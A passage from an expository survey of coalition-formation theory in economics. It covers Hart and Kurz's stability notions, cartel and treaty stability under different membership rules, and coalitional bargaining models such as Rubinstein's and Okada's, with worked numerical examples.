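In a second paper, *Stable Coalition Structures* (1984), Hart and Kurz applied their theory to voting games, including symmetric majority games, in which every voter has one vote. They used the Owen value as each player's payoff. Abe (2016), in *Hedonic Games with Externalities*, reports their result for five voters when three votes are enough to win. The structures 123|4|5 and 123|45, and the same structures with the players relabelled, are stable in all four senses, and no other structure is stable in any of them.

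Each member of a winning trio has an Owen value of 1/3, and no player gets more than 1/3 in any structure, so no member of the trio can gain from a change. The other two voters cannot win on their own, whether or not they unite. In every structure without a coalition of exactly three, at least three players get less than 1/3. Those three can unite and secure 1/3 each whatever the others do, so the structure is not even α-stable.

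The four-voter game of the previous section, in which three votes are needed, works the same way. If players 1 and 2 unite, players 3 and 4 do best to unite in response. Each player then gets 1/4 in the structure 12|34, but any three can form a winning coalition and get 1/3 each. The moves stop at a structure such as 123|4, because the three winners have nothing to gain by moving and player 4 cannot change anything alone.

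In both games the stable winning coalition has just enough members to win, since any more would only reduce each member's share. When the required majority is large, there may be no stable structure. Bloch reports that Hart and Kurz found no α-stable structure for ten voters when eight votes are needed. Since α-stability is the weakest of the four notions, no structure is stable under the other three either.

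The difficulty arises with a coalition of eight, whose members get 1/8 each. Decisions need eight of the ten votes, so any three voters can block one by acting together. Suppose three members leave together and the other five stay united, as they do under δ. The two blocs need each other to win, and neither needs the two remaining voters. Each bloc therefore gets 1/2, and the three who left raise their payoffs from 1/8 to 1/6. With such a high threshold, power depends less on being able to win than on being able to block, and a smaller blocking group divides its power among fewer members.

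### One strong player and several weak ones

Hart and Kurz also studied apex games, which have one strong player, the apex player, and several weak ones. The apex player wins with any one weak player, and the weak players can win without her only if they all unite. A parliament with one large party and several small ones can be an apex game. With player 1 as the apex player and three weak players, the Owen values are as follows.

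| Coalition structure | Strong player | Each of her partners | Each weak player outside her group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1234 | 1/2 | 1/6 | – |
| 123\|4 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 12\|34 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 12\|3\|4 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1\|234 | 0 | – | 1/3 |
| 1\|23\|4 | 1/3 | – | players 2 and 3: 1/6; player 4: 1/3 |
| 1\|2\|3\|4 | 1/2 | – | 1/6 |

Player 1, the strong player, gets more from pairing with player 2 when players 3 and 4 are separate. In 12|3|4, the pair 12 can arrive first, last or between the other two. If it arrives first or last, players 1 and 2 are equally likely to complete a winning group. If it arrives in the middle, player 1 always completes the winning group, because she can win with the one weak player already there and player 2 cannot. Her average share is (1/2 + 1 + 1/2)/3 = 2/3. When 3 and 4 unite, the pair can no longer arrive between them, and player 1's share falls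 to 1/2.

According to Abe's summary, Hart and Kurz found that with three weak players, 12|3|4 is both γ- and δ-stable, while 1|234 is γ-stable but not δ-stable. They also found that with four or more weak players, the only γ-stable structure is the one in which all the weak players unite against the strong one, and no structure is δ-stable.

The union of the weak players is stable under γ only because of a tie. In 1|234 each weak player gets 1/3. If player 2 leaves to join the strong player, players 3 and 4 split up and are each alone, and player 2 gets 1/3 again, so she has no reason to move. The tie persists with more weak players. In a game with n players, a weak player gets 1/(n − 1) both in the union and as the strong player's partner when everyone else is alone. Under δ, the remaining weak players stay together, so player 2 gets 1/2 by leaving and the union is not stable.

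Another tie explains why adding a fourth weak player matters. In 12|3|4|5 the strong player's partner gets 1/4. The four weak players can agree that player 2 will stand alone while 3, 4 and 5 unite. Any two of the resulting three parties can win, so each party gets 1/3. Player 2 rises from 1/4 to 1/3, and players 3, 4 and 5 each rise from 0 to 1/9. With only three weak players, the same move leaves player 2 at 1/3, so she refuses.

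These ties make the predictions fragile. In 1|234 the strong player gets nothing and would pay player 2 a little to desert, and under γ any positive payment would be enough. The valuation rules out such a payment, so the limitation Bloch concedes for fixed rules determines which coalition forms here.

Stability also depends on how a group divides its share. Abe (2016) splits each group's power equally among its members, which gives the same result as the Owen value in symmetric majority games but not in apex games. Under his rule, players 1 and 2 get 1/2 each in both 12|3|4 and 12|34, and he finds both structures stable when deserted partners do not react. Under the Owen value, 12|34 is not stable, because player 1 can replace player 2 with player 3, raising her own payoff from 1/2 to 2/3 and player 3's from 0 to 1/3.

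### Reactions that nobody chooses

Bloch objects that all these notions assume how outsiders react instead of deriving it from what the outsiders want. In the earlier public-goods example, two deserted players prefer to stay together, as model δ assumes, but in the earlier example of Ray and Vohra's three-firm market, two deserted firms prefer to separate, as model γ assumes, so neither model predicts the reaction correctly in both.

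One can defend model γ's rule as a term of the contract rather than a forecast. If all the members have agreed that their treaty lapses when anyone withdraws, the coalition breaks up without the remaining partners choosing to. But those partners could then sign a new treaty with each other, and in the public-goods example they would want to. Players move only once in the naming game, so it cannot include that second treaty.

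Bloch also objects that the players are short-sighted. Each group of deviators considers only the immediate reaction to its move. Under model δ, a firm leaves the three-firm monopoly because it expects to earn 16 instead of 12, but the deserted pair would then separate and the deserter would get 9. Similarly, in Abe's four-player game, player 1 leaves 12|34 hoping to get 6, but the other pair then breaks up and she gets 4, which is less than the 5 she gave up. A player who thought two steps ahead would stay in both cases. The absence of δ-stable cartels and the endless cycle in the four-player game therefore result partly from the players' short-sightedness and not only from their conflicting interests.

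The pessimistic assumption behind α-stability sometimes predicts outsiders' reactions better than the γ assumption that they stay put. With five Cournot firms, for example, 12|34|5 is α-stable but not γ-stable. Firm 1 earns 1/32 there and would earn 1/25 by leaving firm 2 if nobody else moved. But firms 3 and 4 would then earn only 1/50 each, and either could raise this to 1/36 by separating. Firm 1 would then also earn 1/36, less than it had at the start. Under α-stability, firm 1 stays with firm 2 because it fears this reaction. The same fear would deter it even if the other firms had no reason to separate, because α-stability counts every possible reaction, including those that would hurt the outsiders themselves.

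Bloch's remaining objection is that a stable structure may not exist, as in the game with ten voters, and that it is hard to tell in advance which games lack one. Abe's conditions partly address this by guaranteeing a stable structure when merging helps the members, or when it hurts both members and outsiders. They are less useful when merging hurts the members and benefits outsiders, as with cartels. Bloch himself addressed the problem by replacing the simultaneous announcements with a sequence of offers, in which players anticipate one another's responses. In his model, the ten-voter game does have an equilibrium structure.

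## Open doors and closed doors: simultaneous games with other membership rules, 1983–2017

Both of Hart and Kurz's games have closed membership, because nobody can enter a coalition whose members have not named her. In practice, many environmental treaties admit anyone who accepts the terms, while a credit card network may turn a rival away. Economists who applied the theory to cartels, treaties and joint ventures changed the membership rules to fit each case, and the same payoffs produced different coalitions under different rules.

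### A cartel that nobody wants to leave or join

In 1983, the year of Hart and Kurz's first paper, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, studied a market with a single cartel. The cartel sets the price, and the remaining firms, called the fringe, take that price as given. The cartel is stable if it meets two conditions:

- **Internal stability:** no member would earn more by leaving while the other members stay.
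- **External stability:** no outsider would earn more by joining.

Every firm gains from the cartel, but fringe firms gain most because they get the higher price without restricting their output. Even so, d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that a stable cartel always exists if the number of firms is finite and their costs are identical. Suppose firms join one at a time, as long as joining raises their profit. The newest member would then lose by leaving again, and because the firms are identical, so would every other member. Once no other firm would gain by joining, the cartel meets both conditions. The argument fails if each firm is too small to affect the price, because any member could then leave and earn the fringe's higher profit.

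In the public-goods example, only a cartel of two is stable. A member's payoff would fall from 7 to 6 if it left, and the outsider's would fall from 16 to 12 if it joined.

This test allows only one coalition, and everyone outside it stands alone. *The Two-Stage Game Approach to Coalition Formation* (Hagen, von Mouche and Weikard, 2020) describes a more general framework in which players first choose their memberships and a rule turns those choices into a coalition structure. Each coalition then acts as a single player in the market or negotiation that follows. The cartel is the case in which players first choose only whether to join.

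### Letting anyone in

Sang-Seung Yi and Hyukseung Shin's open-membership game allows several coalitions to form. Each player announces an address, and all who announce the same address form a coalition. A coalition therefore cannot refuse anyone who announces its address.

In the public-goods example, full cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium outcome, because one player can move to an empty address and get 16 instead of 12. All three standing alone is not one either, because any player can move to another's address and raise her payoff from 6 to 7. In 12|3, player 3 would lose by joining the pair. Player 1 would get 6 instead of 7 by standing alone, and would still get 7 by moving to player 3's address. The only Nash equilibrium outcomes therefore have two players together and one outside.

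The exclusive-membership game is the same as model δ. Under both the open and the exclusive rule, a departing player's partners stay together, so the rules differ only in whether an outsider can enter without consent. The table shows which structures survive in the public-goods example.

| Membership rule | No single player gains by changing | No group gains by changing either |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 12\|3, 13\|2, 23\|1 | none |
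| Exclusive (model δ) | 12\|3, 13\|2, 23\|1, 1\|2\|3 | 12\|3, 13\|2, 23\|1 |
| Unanimous (model γ) | all five | 123, 12\|3, 13\|2, 23\|1 |

Open membership has no strong equilibrium here because players 1 and 2 can both move to player 3's address and force her into full cooperation, which raises their payoffs from 7 to 12. But they are unlikely to carry out this plan, because if player 1 moves, player 2 does better to stay and get 16. Nash equilibrium therefore seems a more sensible test for this game.

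A group's right to exclude newcomers matters only if its members would want to use it. In *Stable Partitions in a Model with Group-Dependent Feasible Sets*, Le Breton and Weber (2003) study a game in which players choose an alternative, such as a party platform, and those who choose the same one form a group. Members never lose from a newcomer who accepts their platform, and other groups do not affect them. They proved that the strong equilibria of this open-membership game correspond exactly to the outcomes in the core.

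### Ventures that shut out rivals

With negative externalities, outsiders want to get in and members may want to keep them out. Yi (1998), in *Endogenous formation of joint ventures with efficiency gains*, studied firms that share productive assets but still compete for customers. In an example Yi takes from Bloch, each additional partner lowers a firm's cost per unit by the same amount. Apart from a constant factor, a firm in a venture of size n earns

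[ A + (N + 1)n − Σ nⱼ² ]²,

where N is the number of firms, the sum runs over the sizes of all the ventures, and A measures how far the highest price that any customer would pay exceeds the basic cost. With four firms and A = 6, the profits are as follows.

| Coalition structure | Each firm with partners | Each firm alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1234 | 100 | – |
| 123\|4 | 121 | 1 |
| 12\|34 | 64 | – |
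| 12\|3\|4 | 100 | 25 |
| 1\|2\|3\|4 | – | 49 |

Under open membership, a firm in the smallest venture can always gain by moving to one at least as large, so the only equilibrium is a single venture of all four firms, in which each earns 100. If members can refuse entry, three firms shut out the fourth and earn 121 each. Admitting it would lower its unit cost by three steps and theirs by only one, making a weak competitor their equal. With exclusive membership, 123|4 is the only stable structure by all four of Hart and Kurz's stability notions, because three firms can secure 121 each whatever the fourth does.

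Consumers lose too, because the venture of all four firms produces the most output at the lowest price. By Yi's formula, exclusion in this example reduces the total benefit to consumers and firms by 21.5%.

An entry fee could solve the problem here, because the fourth firm would gain 99 by joining and the other three would lose only 63 in total. But a fee would not work with six firms and A = 20. Five insiders then earn 841 each and the outsider earns 1, whereas each firm would earn 676 if all six joined. The outsider would gain 675 by joining, but the insiders would lose 825 in total. Firms bargaining among themselves ignore what consumers would gain, so Yi sees a case for requiring large ventures to admit rivals.

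Yi's closed-door rule is Bloch's sequential game, in which a coalition forms only if everyone invited agrees. In the linear example, this produces one venture with about three quarters of the firms and a second with the rest. If the benefits of size accelerate fast enough, all the firms join together. If the growth in benefits slows as ventures get larger, the number of ventures rises with the number of firms.

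Dean Witter, which issued the Discover card, sued over such a rule after the Visa network refused to admit it. Visa replied that its rules protected its members' past investments. Yi's model leaves out such investments, but open access may discourage firms from investing early if latecomers can share the results.

Customs unions have similar effects. Yi (1996), in *Endogenous formation of customs unions under imperfect competition*, found that a union makes its members better off as a group and non-members worse off. If any country may join, a union expands until it includes every country, which amounts to global free trade.

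### Groups that benefit outsiders

An open door can be harmful even with positive externalities, when outsiders seldom want to join, because it lets members leave for other coalitions that would rather not have them. Showing this takes four players, because the open and exclusive rules both lead to a pair in the three-player example.

Suppose that four players benefit equally from a public good and that contributing z units costs (2/3)z^(3/2). A coalition that maximises its members' total payoff will have each of its s members contribute s². Multiplied by 3 to give whole numbers, the payoffs are:

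| Coalition structure | Each player with partners | Each player alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1234 | 64 | – |
| 123\|4 | 30 | 82 |
| 12\|34 | 32 | – |
| 12\|3\|4 | 14 | 28 |
| 1\|2\|3\|4 | – | 10 |

Under open membership, 123|4 breaks up because player 3 can join player 4 and get 32 instead of 30, although this cuts player 4's payoff from 82 to 32. The only equilibrium is 12|34, with a total of 128. Under exclusive membership, player 4 can refuse, so player 3's only alternative is to stand alone and get 28. She stays in the trio, and 123|4 is the only strong equilibrium, with a total of 172. Full cooperation would yield 256, but neither rule produces it because any one player would leave to get 82.

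Yi and Shin (2000), in *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers*, found the same pattern for research whose results leak to outsiders. When the leaks are large, exclusive membership leads to more concentrated coalitions and more investment in research than open membership does. The firms rarely all join together under either rule, so Yi and Shin suggest subsidising wider participation.

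*Membership Rules and Stability of Coalition Structures in Positive Externality Games* (Finus and Rundshagen 2009) extended the comparison to six rules. Agreements were easier to sustain if members could exclude others, and easier still if forming a coalition required broader consent. Simulations of climate policy give similar results. In a combined model of the economy and the climate, Eyckmans and Finus (2003) found that treaties with exclusive membership and unanimous decisions did better than open ones. *The Effect of Membership Rules and Voting Schemes* reports the same ranking in a model with twelve world regions.

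### Three signatories or a hundred

In 1993 Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco, and in 1994 Scott Barrett, applied the tests of internal and external stability to pollution treaties, and they found that stable treaties are often small. A simple model shows why. Suppose there are N countries, each benefits one for one from the total cut in emissions, and a cut of z costs z²/2. Outsiders then cut 1 each, and the members of a treaty with s signatories cut s each. A signatory's payoff is s²/2 + N − s. If it leaves, it saves most of its costs and still benefits from the others' cuts, and its payoff becomes (s − 1)² + N − s + 1/2. Staying is at least as good only if

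(s − 1)(s − 3) ≤ 0,

so no treaty with more than three signatories is stable, however many countries there are. With 100 countries, the payoffs are as follows.

| Signatories | Each signatory | Each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 99.5 |
| 3 | 101.5 | 105.5 |
| 99 | 4,901.5 | 9,801.5 |
| 100 | 5,000 | – |

Barrett found that many countries will sign only if the treaty achieves little more than they would have achieved separately. Hagen and colleagues note that this "paradox of cooperation" still lacks a general proof.

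Chander and Tulkens (1997), in *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, reached a much more hopeful conclusion by assuming that when a group deserts, all the countries outside it act alone, as in model γ. The γ-core is the set of payoff divisions that no group can improve on under this assumption. In the example with 100 countries, a lone deserter then expects 99.5 instead of 9,801.5, and any larger group of deserters gets less than 5,000 per member, so equal sharing is in the γ-core.

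Chander and Tulkens proved that the γ-core of their pollution model is never empty. Their proof specifies how much each country should cut its pollution and what payments countries should make to each other. Payments matter because countries differ in what they lose from pollution and what they pay to reduce it. In the public-goods example, payments allow many divisions of the total of 36. A lone player can secure 6 and a pair 14, so any division that gives each player between 6 and 22 is in the γ-core.

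### Would the others really break up?

The two forecasts also lead to different results in other settings. In *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Contests*, groups compete for a prize. If the rest of a group stays together when a member leaves, the only stable outcome is for everyone to compete alone. Under the paper's other rule, larger groups can also be stable.

Taken literally, the γ forecast is hard to believe for treaties. If one of 100 countries leaves, the remaining 99 get 4,901.5 each by staying together and 99.5 each by splitting up.

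Chander (2003), in *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation*, answers that countries care about where the negotiations will end, not about the next step. Suppose player 1 has left full cooperation in the public-goods example, so the structure is 23|1. If player 2 also leaves, each player gets 6 alone, and all three can gain by returning to full cooperation. Player 2 accepts 6 for a while to get 12 later, and player 1 ends up with 12 instead of 16.

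Chander (2015), in *A Farsighted Stable Set for Partition Function Games*, builds this idea into a repeated game. Players start alone, and each announces whether she wants to stay alone or join others. If everyone ends up alone, they play again. Players 2 and 3 may refuse to form a pair while player 1 stays out, because a pair would end the game with 7 each and waiting could bring them 12.

Chander's theorem shows that the game can support full cooperation but does not guarantee it. There is also an equilibrium in which player 1 always stays alone and players 2 and 3 always join together. Player 1 gets 16 and has no reason to change. If player 2 refused to join, she would get 6 in that round and 7 in the next, so she does better to join at once. Which equilibrium occurs depends on whether player 1 or the other two can hold out more convincingly.

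Countries might also leave one at a time instead of all at once. In the example with 100 countries, a signatory of a five-country treaty gets 107.5. If it leaves, it gets 111.5 at first, but each of the four remaining members would then gain by leaving. The treaty would shrink to three, and the first deserter would get 105.5. A country that foresees this will stay, so a treaty of five can hold even though it fails the test of internal stability. Vosooghi found that much larger treaties can last in a climate model with farsighted countries than under internal and external stability. This supports Chander's view that deserters should fear further departures, but it does not require all the remaining members to leave.

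### Naming the whole coalition structure

In all these games a player's announcement concerns only her own group, although her payoff also depends on how the others are grouped. Levando (2016), in *Formation of coalition structures as a non-cooperative game 1*, therefore lets each player name an entire coalition structure. With four players, each chooses among 15 structures instead of the eight coalitions she could name in Hart and Kurz's games.

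Levando's example is a company dinner for a president, a senior vice-president and two other vice-presidents. Everyone wants to sit with the president, who wants to sit only with the senior vice-president. The president and the senior vice-president would also like the other two to sit apart, to keep them from exchanging rumours. If the other two sit apart, the president and the senior vice-president get 10 each and the others get 3 each. If the other two share a table, the president and the senior vice-president get 8 each and the others get 5 each. A player who can name only her own table cannot express a preference between these two arrangements.

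A table forms only if everyone at it agrees, and anyone without such an agreement eats alone. The two junior vice-presidents cannot sit with the president, so they sit together, and the president and the senior vice-president cannot prevent it. The result is 8, 8, 5 and 5. But Hart and Kurz's players could reach the same seating by naming only their own tables, because under this rule a wish about other people's tables has no effect. Levando's longer announcements would make a difference under a rule that counted such wishes, such as one that let two firms make their merger conditional on their rivals staying separate.

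Levando's strategies also include what each player will do once the groups have formed. By Nash's general theorem, every such game has an equilibrium if players may choose at random among their strategies, though the equilibrium may give only the probabilities of different structures. Hart and Kurz's games also have a Nash equilibrium.

Levando (2017), in *Formation of coalition structures as a non-cooperative game*, applies the approach to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players do better if both show restraint than if neither does, but each gains by not showing it. The players choose whether to be together and whether to show restraint. If each gets a small bonus for being together, the only equilibrium puts them in one coalition, but neither shows restraint. In the other models in this section, a coalition acts as one player, while Levando's players can join a coalition without agreeing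 on what to do in it.

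## Making offers: coalitional bargaining without externalities, 1981–1996

In the naming games of the last two sections, players choose their partners but cannot bargain over terms. The strong player in the apex game, for example, cannot win over a weak one by offering her a larger share. From 1981 onwards, theorists developed models in which players can make such offers. One player proposes a coalition and a division of its worth, and a refusal by anyone she invites delays everybody. The same negotiation therefore determines both the members of a coalition and their shares.

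The models in this section start from a characteristic function, so what a group earns does not depend on how outsiders form coalitions. Ray and Vohra's *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures* (1999) later extended them to partition functions.

### What a refusal is worth

In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two players divide one unit of money. One proposes a split. If the other refuses, she makes a proposal in the next round, and they alternate in this way without limit until one accepts. Money received one round later is worth d times as much, where the discount factor d lies between 0 and 1.

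Call the smallest share a player will accept her price, r. A player who refuses becomes the proposer in the next round, pays the other player r and keeps 1 − r, which is worth d(1 − r) today. She will therefore accept any offer of at least that much, so

r = d(1 − r), which gives r = d/(1 + d).

The proposer keeps a share of 1/(1 + d), where d is the discount factor. With d = 0.9, she gets 0.526 and the other player 0.474. The split approaches half each as the players become more patient. They agree in the first round, although the threat of delay determines the split.

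Rubinstein proved that no other subgame perfect equilibrium exists. Let H and L be the highest and lowest values of refusing an offer in any equilibrium. A proposer never needs to offer more than H, so L ≥ d(1 − H). She can never keep more than 1 − L, so H ≤ d(1 − L). Substituting each inequality into the other gives L ≥ d/(1 + d) and H ≤ d/(1 + d), so the only possible value is d/(1 + d).

In Ray and Vohra's survey, a player who refuses an offer makes the next proposal with probability m, and otherwise somebody else does. The smallest share she will accept is then dm/((1 − d) + 2dm). If m is only 0.1, the first proposer has a large advantage when d = 0.9, because the other player will accept as little as 0.32. At d = 0.99 the smallest acceptable share is already 0.48. As long as m is above zero, the split approaches one half as d approaches 1.

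The same reasoning works for n players who can earn something only if all of them agree. If player i refuses, then with probability m she proposes next, pays the others their prices and keeps the rest. Otherwise she again receives her own price. So

rᵢ = d[ m(1 − sum of the others' prices) + (1 − m)rᵢ ].

Collecting the terms in rᵢ gives (1 − d)rᵢ = dm(1 − sum of all prices). The right-hand side is the same for every player, so all prices are equal, and

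r = dm/((1 − d) + dmn).

With three players and d = 0.9, each responder gets 0.32 and the proposer gets 0.36 if whoever refuses an offer always makes the next one. If a fair lottery picks each proposer, m is 1/3, so each responder gets 0.3 and the proposer gets 0.4. In both cases, each player's share approaches 1/3 as d approaches 1.

### Why theorists assume that players ignore the past

The calculation for n players assumes that the least a player will accept never depends on earlier rounds. With two players this follows from subgame perfection, but with three or more it does not, and without the assumption almost any division can be an equilibrium.

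Avner Shaked and María Herrero showed why three players bargaining over one unit can agree on any division of it in equilibrium. Let d be the value today of getting the whole unit in the next round, and suppose d is above 1/2. Suppose also that the players expect to give everything to player 1, but player 2 proposes something else. At least one of the other two gets half or less under that proposal. If she refuses, everybody then expects the next agreement to give her the whole unit. Refusing is therefore better for her than accepting, so player 2 gains nothing by departing from the expected division. Refusing the expected division brings no gain either, because the players return to it in the next round. The same argument works for any other division. It fails with two players, because the proposer can always offer her only opponent d, the most that a refusal could bring.

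To avoid this, theorists restrict attention to stationary equilibria, in which players react only to the current offer and to who is still bargaining. This rules out the rewards for refusing that Shaked's and Herrero's argument relies on. Ray and Vohra concede that there is "no logically convincing way" to exclude the other equilibria, and treat stationary behaviour as a natural focal point. Most of the predictions below depend on the assumption of stationarity, which makes them less convincing for a small group of negotiators who remember one another's past conduct and can punish a defector.

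Even stationary equilibria need not give unique expected payoffs. In *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining*, Evdokimov (2026) constructs three-player games in which a lottery picks the proposer, every larger group earns more, and agreement is immediate, yet more than one set of expected payoffs is possible. He proves that the payoffs are unique if agreement is always immediate and players are substitutes, which means roughly that when one partner demands more, a proposer does not drop another whose demand is unchanged. Three-player majority games also have unique payoffs if agreement is immediate.

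### Who speaks next

In Reinhard Selten's 1981 game, players propose coalitions and payoff divisions until they reach an agreement. Okada reports in *Cooperation and Institution in Games* (2014) that the game's equilibria are closely connected to the stable demand vector, an older concept from cooperative game theory. It assigns each player a demand such that every player can find a group able to meet its members' demands, and no group could give its members more than they demand. In the majority game, a demand of one half by each player forms such a vector.

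Later models differ mainly in what follows a refusal. In *A Noncooperative Theory of Coalitional Bargaining* (Chatterjee, Dutta and colleagues, 1993), a fixed order determines who starts, and the first player to refuse makes the next proposal. A group that agrees leaves with its worth, and the others keep bargaining until everyone belongs to a coalition. David Baron and John Ferejohn's 1989 model of a legislature instead picks each round's proposer by lottery and ends once a winning coalition forms. In 1996 Akira Okada extended the lottery to any superadditive game and let the remaining players continue after a group left.

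The majority game, in which any two of three players can divide one unit, shows how much this matters. In both versions the proposer invites only one partner, because the third player would take a share without adding to the total.

If the player who refuses an offer makes the next one, the two partners bargain as in Rubinstein's model, so the proposer gets 1/(1 + d) and her partner d/(1 + d). If a lottery picks the proposer, each of the three players expects 1/3 before the draw, since they are interchangeable and always agree at once. A refusal leads to a new draw one round later, so a partner accepts d/3 and the proposer keeps 1 − d/3. As d approaches 1, this split approaches two thirds to one third.

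Under the lottery, the shares stay unequal even when players are patient, because a player who refuses an offer risks exclusion. After refusing, she has a one-in-three chance of proposing, a one-in-three chance of being invited by another player, and a one-in-three chance of being left out when the other two agree. Under the other rule, a player who refuses makes the next offer, so nobody can exclude her.

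### Offers that players make to be refused

The right to speak next can also cause delay. In an example from Ray's *Binding Agreements II* (2006), any two of players 2, 3 and 4 can earn 100 together, while player 1 can earn only 50 with any one of them. No other coalition earns anything. A player who refuses an offer speaks next, and d is 0.9.

Each of the three strong players will accept no less than 47.4, because she could refuse and form a pair worth 100. If player 1 offers one of them that much, player 1 keeps 2.6. If player 1 instead makes an offer that nobody would accept, the player who refuses it pairs up with another strong player, which leaves player 1 with the third. Those two then split 50 almost equally, so player 1 gets at least 21, even allowing for the lost round.

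Ray does not take the delay very seriously, since it would disappear if player 1 could pass. But it complicates the theory, because the simple equations for prices no longer hold when some offers are meant to be rejected.

In Okada's 1996 model, delay cannot happen. Before a proposer is drawn, the players' expected payoffs add up to no more than the worth of the grand coalition, and each player will accept d times her expected payoff. A proposer could therefore invite everybody, offer the others the least they would accept, and keep more than she would get if her proposal were refused. This argument fails under the refuser-proposes rule, because every player demands as much as if she were about to propose, and these demands can add up to more than the group has to divide.

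### When everybody joins

Suppose that all the players form the grand coalition immediately, whoever starts. The formula for n players then gives everyone the same price, multiplied by v(N), the worth of the grand coalition. A proposer who preferred a smaller group S, with s members, would save the prices of the n − s players she left out. She has no reason to do this only if v(N) − (n − s)r is at least v(S). Substituting the price gives

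v(N) × [(1 − d) + dms] / [(1 − d) + dmn] ≥ v(S).

As d approaches 1, the fraction approaches s/n and m drops out, which leaves

v(N)/n ≥ v(S)/s for every group S.

When players are patient and a player who refuses an offer has any positive chance of making the next one, full cooperation requires that no smaller coalition have a higher worth per head than the coalition of all players. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that this condition is also sufficient in their model if groups always gain by merging. Okada proved the same for a model in which every player is equally likely to make the next offer. Ray and Vohra left open whether the condition is sufficient for rules between these two.

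Suppose that each pair is worth 1 and all three players together are worth 1 + e, with e below 0.5. A pair earns 0.5 per head, while the trio earns (1 + e)/3, which is less than 0.5. Under the refuser-proposes rule, patient players therefore form a pair, and the extra e is lost. A third member would add only e but would ask for about 0.5.

Under the lottery, players accept smaller shares. If e is below 1/3, the share of about 1/3 that a third member requires is still too large, and again a pair forms. If e is between 1/3 and 1/2, proposers in the only equilibrium sometimes invite one partner and sometimes two. At e = 0.4, patient players form the grand coalition half of the time.

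Impatience makes the inequality above easier to satisfy. With e = 0.2, it holds under the lottery if d is at most 0.5, and under the refuser-proposes rule if d is at most 0.25. Impatient players accept small shares, so inviting everyone can be worthwhile for the proposer.

Coase's argument about efficient bargaining therefore fails in this example. Ray traces the failure to the need to compensate partners. A proposer chooses the group that leaves her the most, which may not be the group that earns the most. If only one player could ever make offers, she would keep the whole surplus and so would choose the most productive group.

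Ray and Vohra illustrate this with a ringleader who picks a group, divides a fraction k of its worth equally among all members, including herself, and keeps the rest. A pair is worth 1 and the trio is worth 1 + e, so she gets 1 − k/2 in a pair and (1 + e)(1 − 2k/3) in the trio. The trio gives her at least as much as a pair when k is at most 6e/(1 + 4e). With e = 0.2, she is willing to include everyone if she has to share at most two thirds of the worth.

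### When the outcome depends on who starts

The worth-per-head condition is about whether players reach full cooperation no matter who starts. A game that fails it can still reach full cooperation when certain players start. Suppose that players 1 and 2 are worth 3 together, all three players are worth 4, and every other group is worth almost nothing. The pair is worth 1.5 per head and the trio only 1.33, so the game fails the condition.

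Under the refuser-proposes rule with d = 0.9, players 1 and 2 each accept no less than 1.42, because either could refuse and form the pair with the other. If player 3 starts, she has to invite both. She offers them 2.84 in total and keeps 1.16, so the three players share the full 4. If player 1 starts, adding player 3 to the pair would bring in 1 more, but player 3 would accept no less than 1.04, because she too could refuse and make the next offer. Player 1 therefore leaves her out, and the total is 3.

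The difference of 0.04 shrinks to zero as d approaches 1 but never changes sign. The efficient outcome approaches 1.5, 1.5 and 1, which is in the core. Ray shows more generally that if the players reach an efficient agreement from at least one starting point, however patient they become, the payoffs approach a division in the core. So patient players never reach full efficiency in a game with an empty core, such as the one with pairs worth 1 and e below 0.5.

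Ray also gives a procedure for finding the limiting prices. It starts with the groups that have the highest worth per head and gives each of their members that amount. Among the remaining players, it then finds the group that can earn the most per head after paying any partners it needs from the earlier groups, gives each member that amount, and repeats. Here players 1 and 2 get 1.5 each, and player 3 gets 4 − 3 = 1. If the prices add up to more than the grand coalition is worth, patient players cannot all agree, whoever proposes first.

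Under a fair lottery, the starting player matters much less in this example. With d = 0.9, players 1 and 2 include player 3 about 95% of the time, and they always do so as d approaches 1. Changing the odds can remove the problem altogether. Okada proved that when patient players all join together under a lottery, each receives a share of the total equal to her chance of proposing. They can all join together only if this division is in the core. If players 1 and 2 each propose with probability 3/8 and player 3 with probability 1/4, their expected payoffs are 1.5, 1.5 and 1, and all three join together whoever proposes.

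### One employer and two workers

The protocol can affect both which coalition forms and the terms its members agree to. Suppose an employer produces 1 with one worker and 1.2 with two, while the workers produce nothing without her. The core is non-empty and includes, for example, a payoff of 1 to the employer and 0.1 to each worker.

With patient players, three sets of rules give the following results.

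| Rule | Who works | Employer | Each worker hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever refuses proposes next | one worker | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A fair lottery picks every proposer | almost always both | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The employer bargains with each worker in turn inside the firm | both | 0.73 | 0.23 |

Under the refuser-proposes rule, a worker who turns down an offer can immediately propose an equal split to the employer, so the employer must offer each worker about one half. The employer will not pay that for a second worker who adds only 0.2, so one worker stays unemployed although both would gladly work for less.

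The lottery weakens the workers, because a worker who refuses may never receive another offer. The least each worker will accept falls to what she adds, 0.2, so the employer is indifferent between hiring one worker and two. By Okada's formula, one worker is left out with probability 44% at d = 0.9 and 6% at d = 0.99. Okada (2012), in *The Stationary Equilibrium of Three-Person Cooperative Games*, attributes this trend to the employer being a "central" player, one who belongs to every coalition that forms. Having such a player is enough to make the outcome efficient in the limit.

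The limiting payoffs of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 also illustrate a theorem in Compte and Jehiel's *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution* (2010). The theorem covers games where a lottery picks the proposer and only one team can form. If an efficient stationary equilibrium exists as players become patient, its payoffs approach the core division with the largest product of payoffs. In 1950 John Nash had proposed maximising the product of the gains in two-person bargaining, and here the maximum is taken only over divisions in the core.

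The last row of the table comes from Lars Stole and Jeffrey Zwiebel's 1996 model. Both workers already have jobs, each bargains one-on-one with the employer, and if one worker leaves, the employer and the remaining worker renegotiate. The resulting payoffs are the Shapley value. Whether this model or a lottery is more appropriate depends on whether the workers are already inside the firm when they negotiate.

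### Games that theorists build to reach a known answer

Stole and Zwiebel analyzed a bargaining setting and found that it led to the Shapley value, while others chose a cooperative solution first and looked for rules that would lead self-interested players to it.

Motty Perry and Philip Reny did this for the core in 1994. Time in their game runs continuously, so players need not wait for a turn to make a proposal. If a group could do better than under the current plan, one of its members can propose an alternative before anybody leaves. This removes the first-proposer advantage that keeps player 3 out in the example with worths of 3 and 4.

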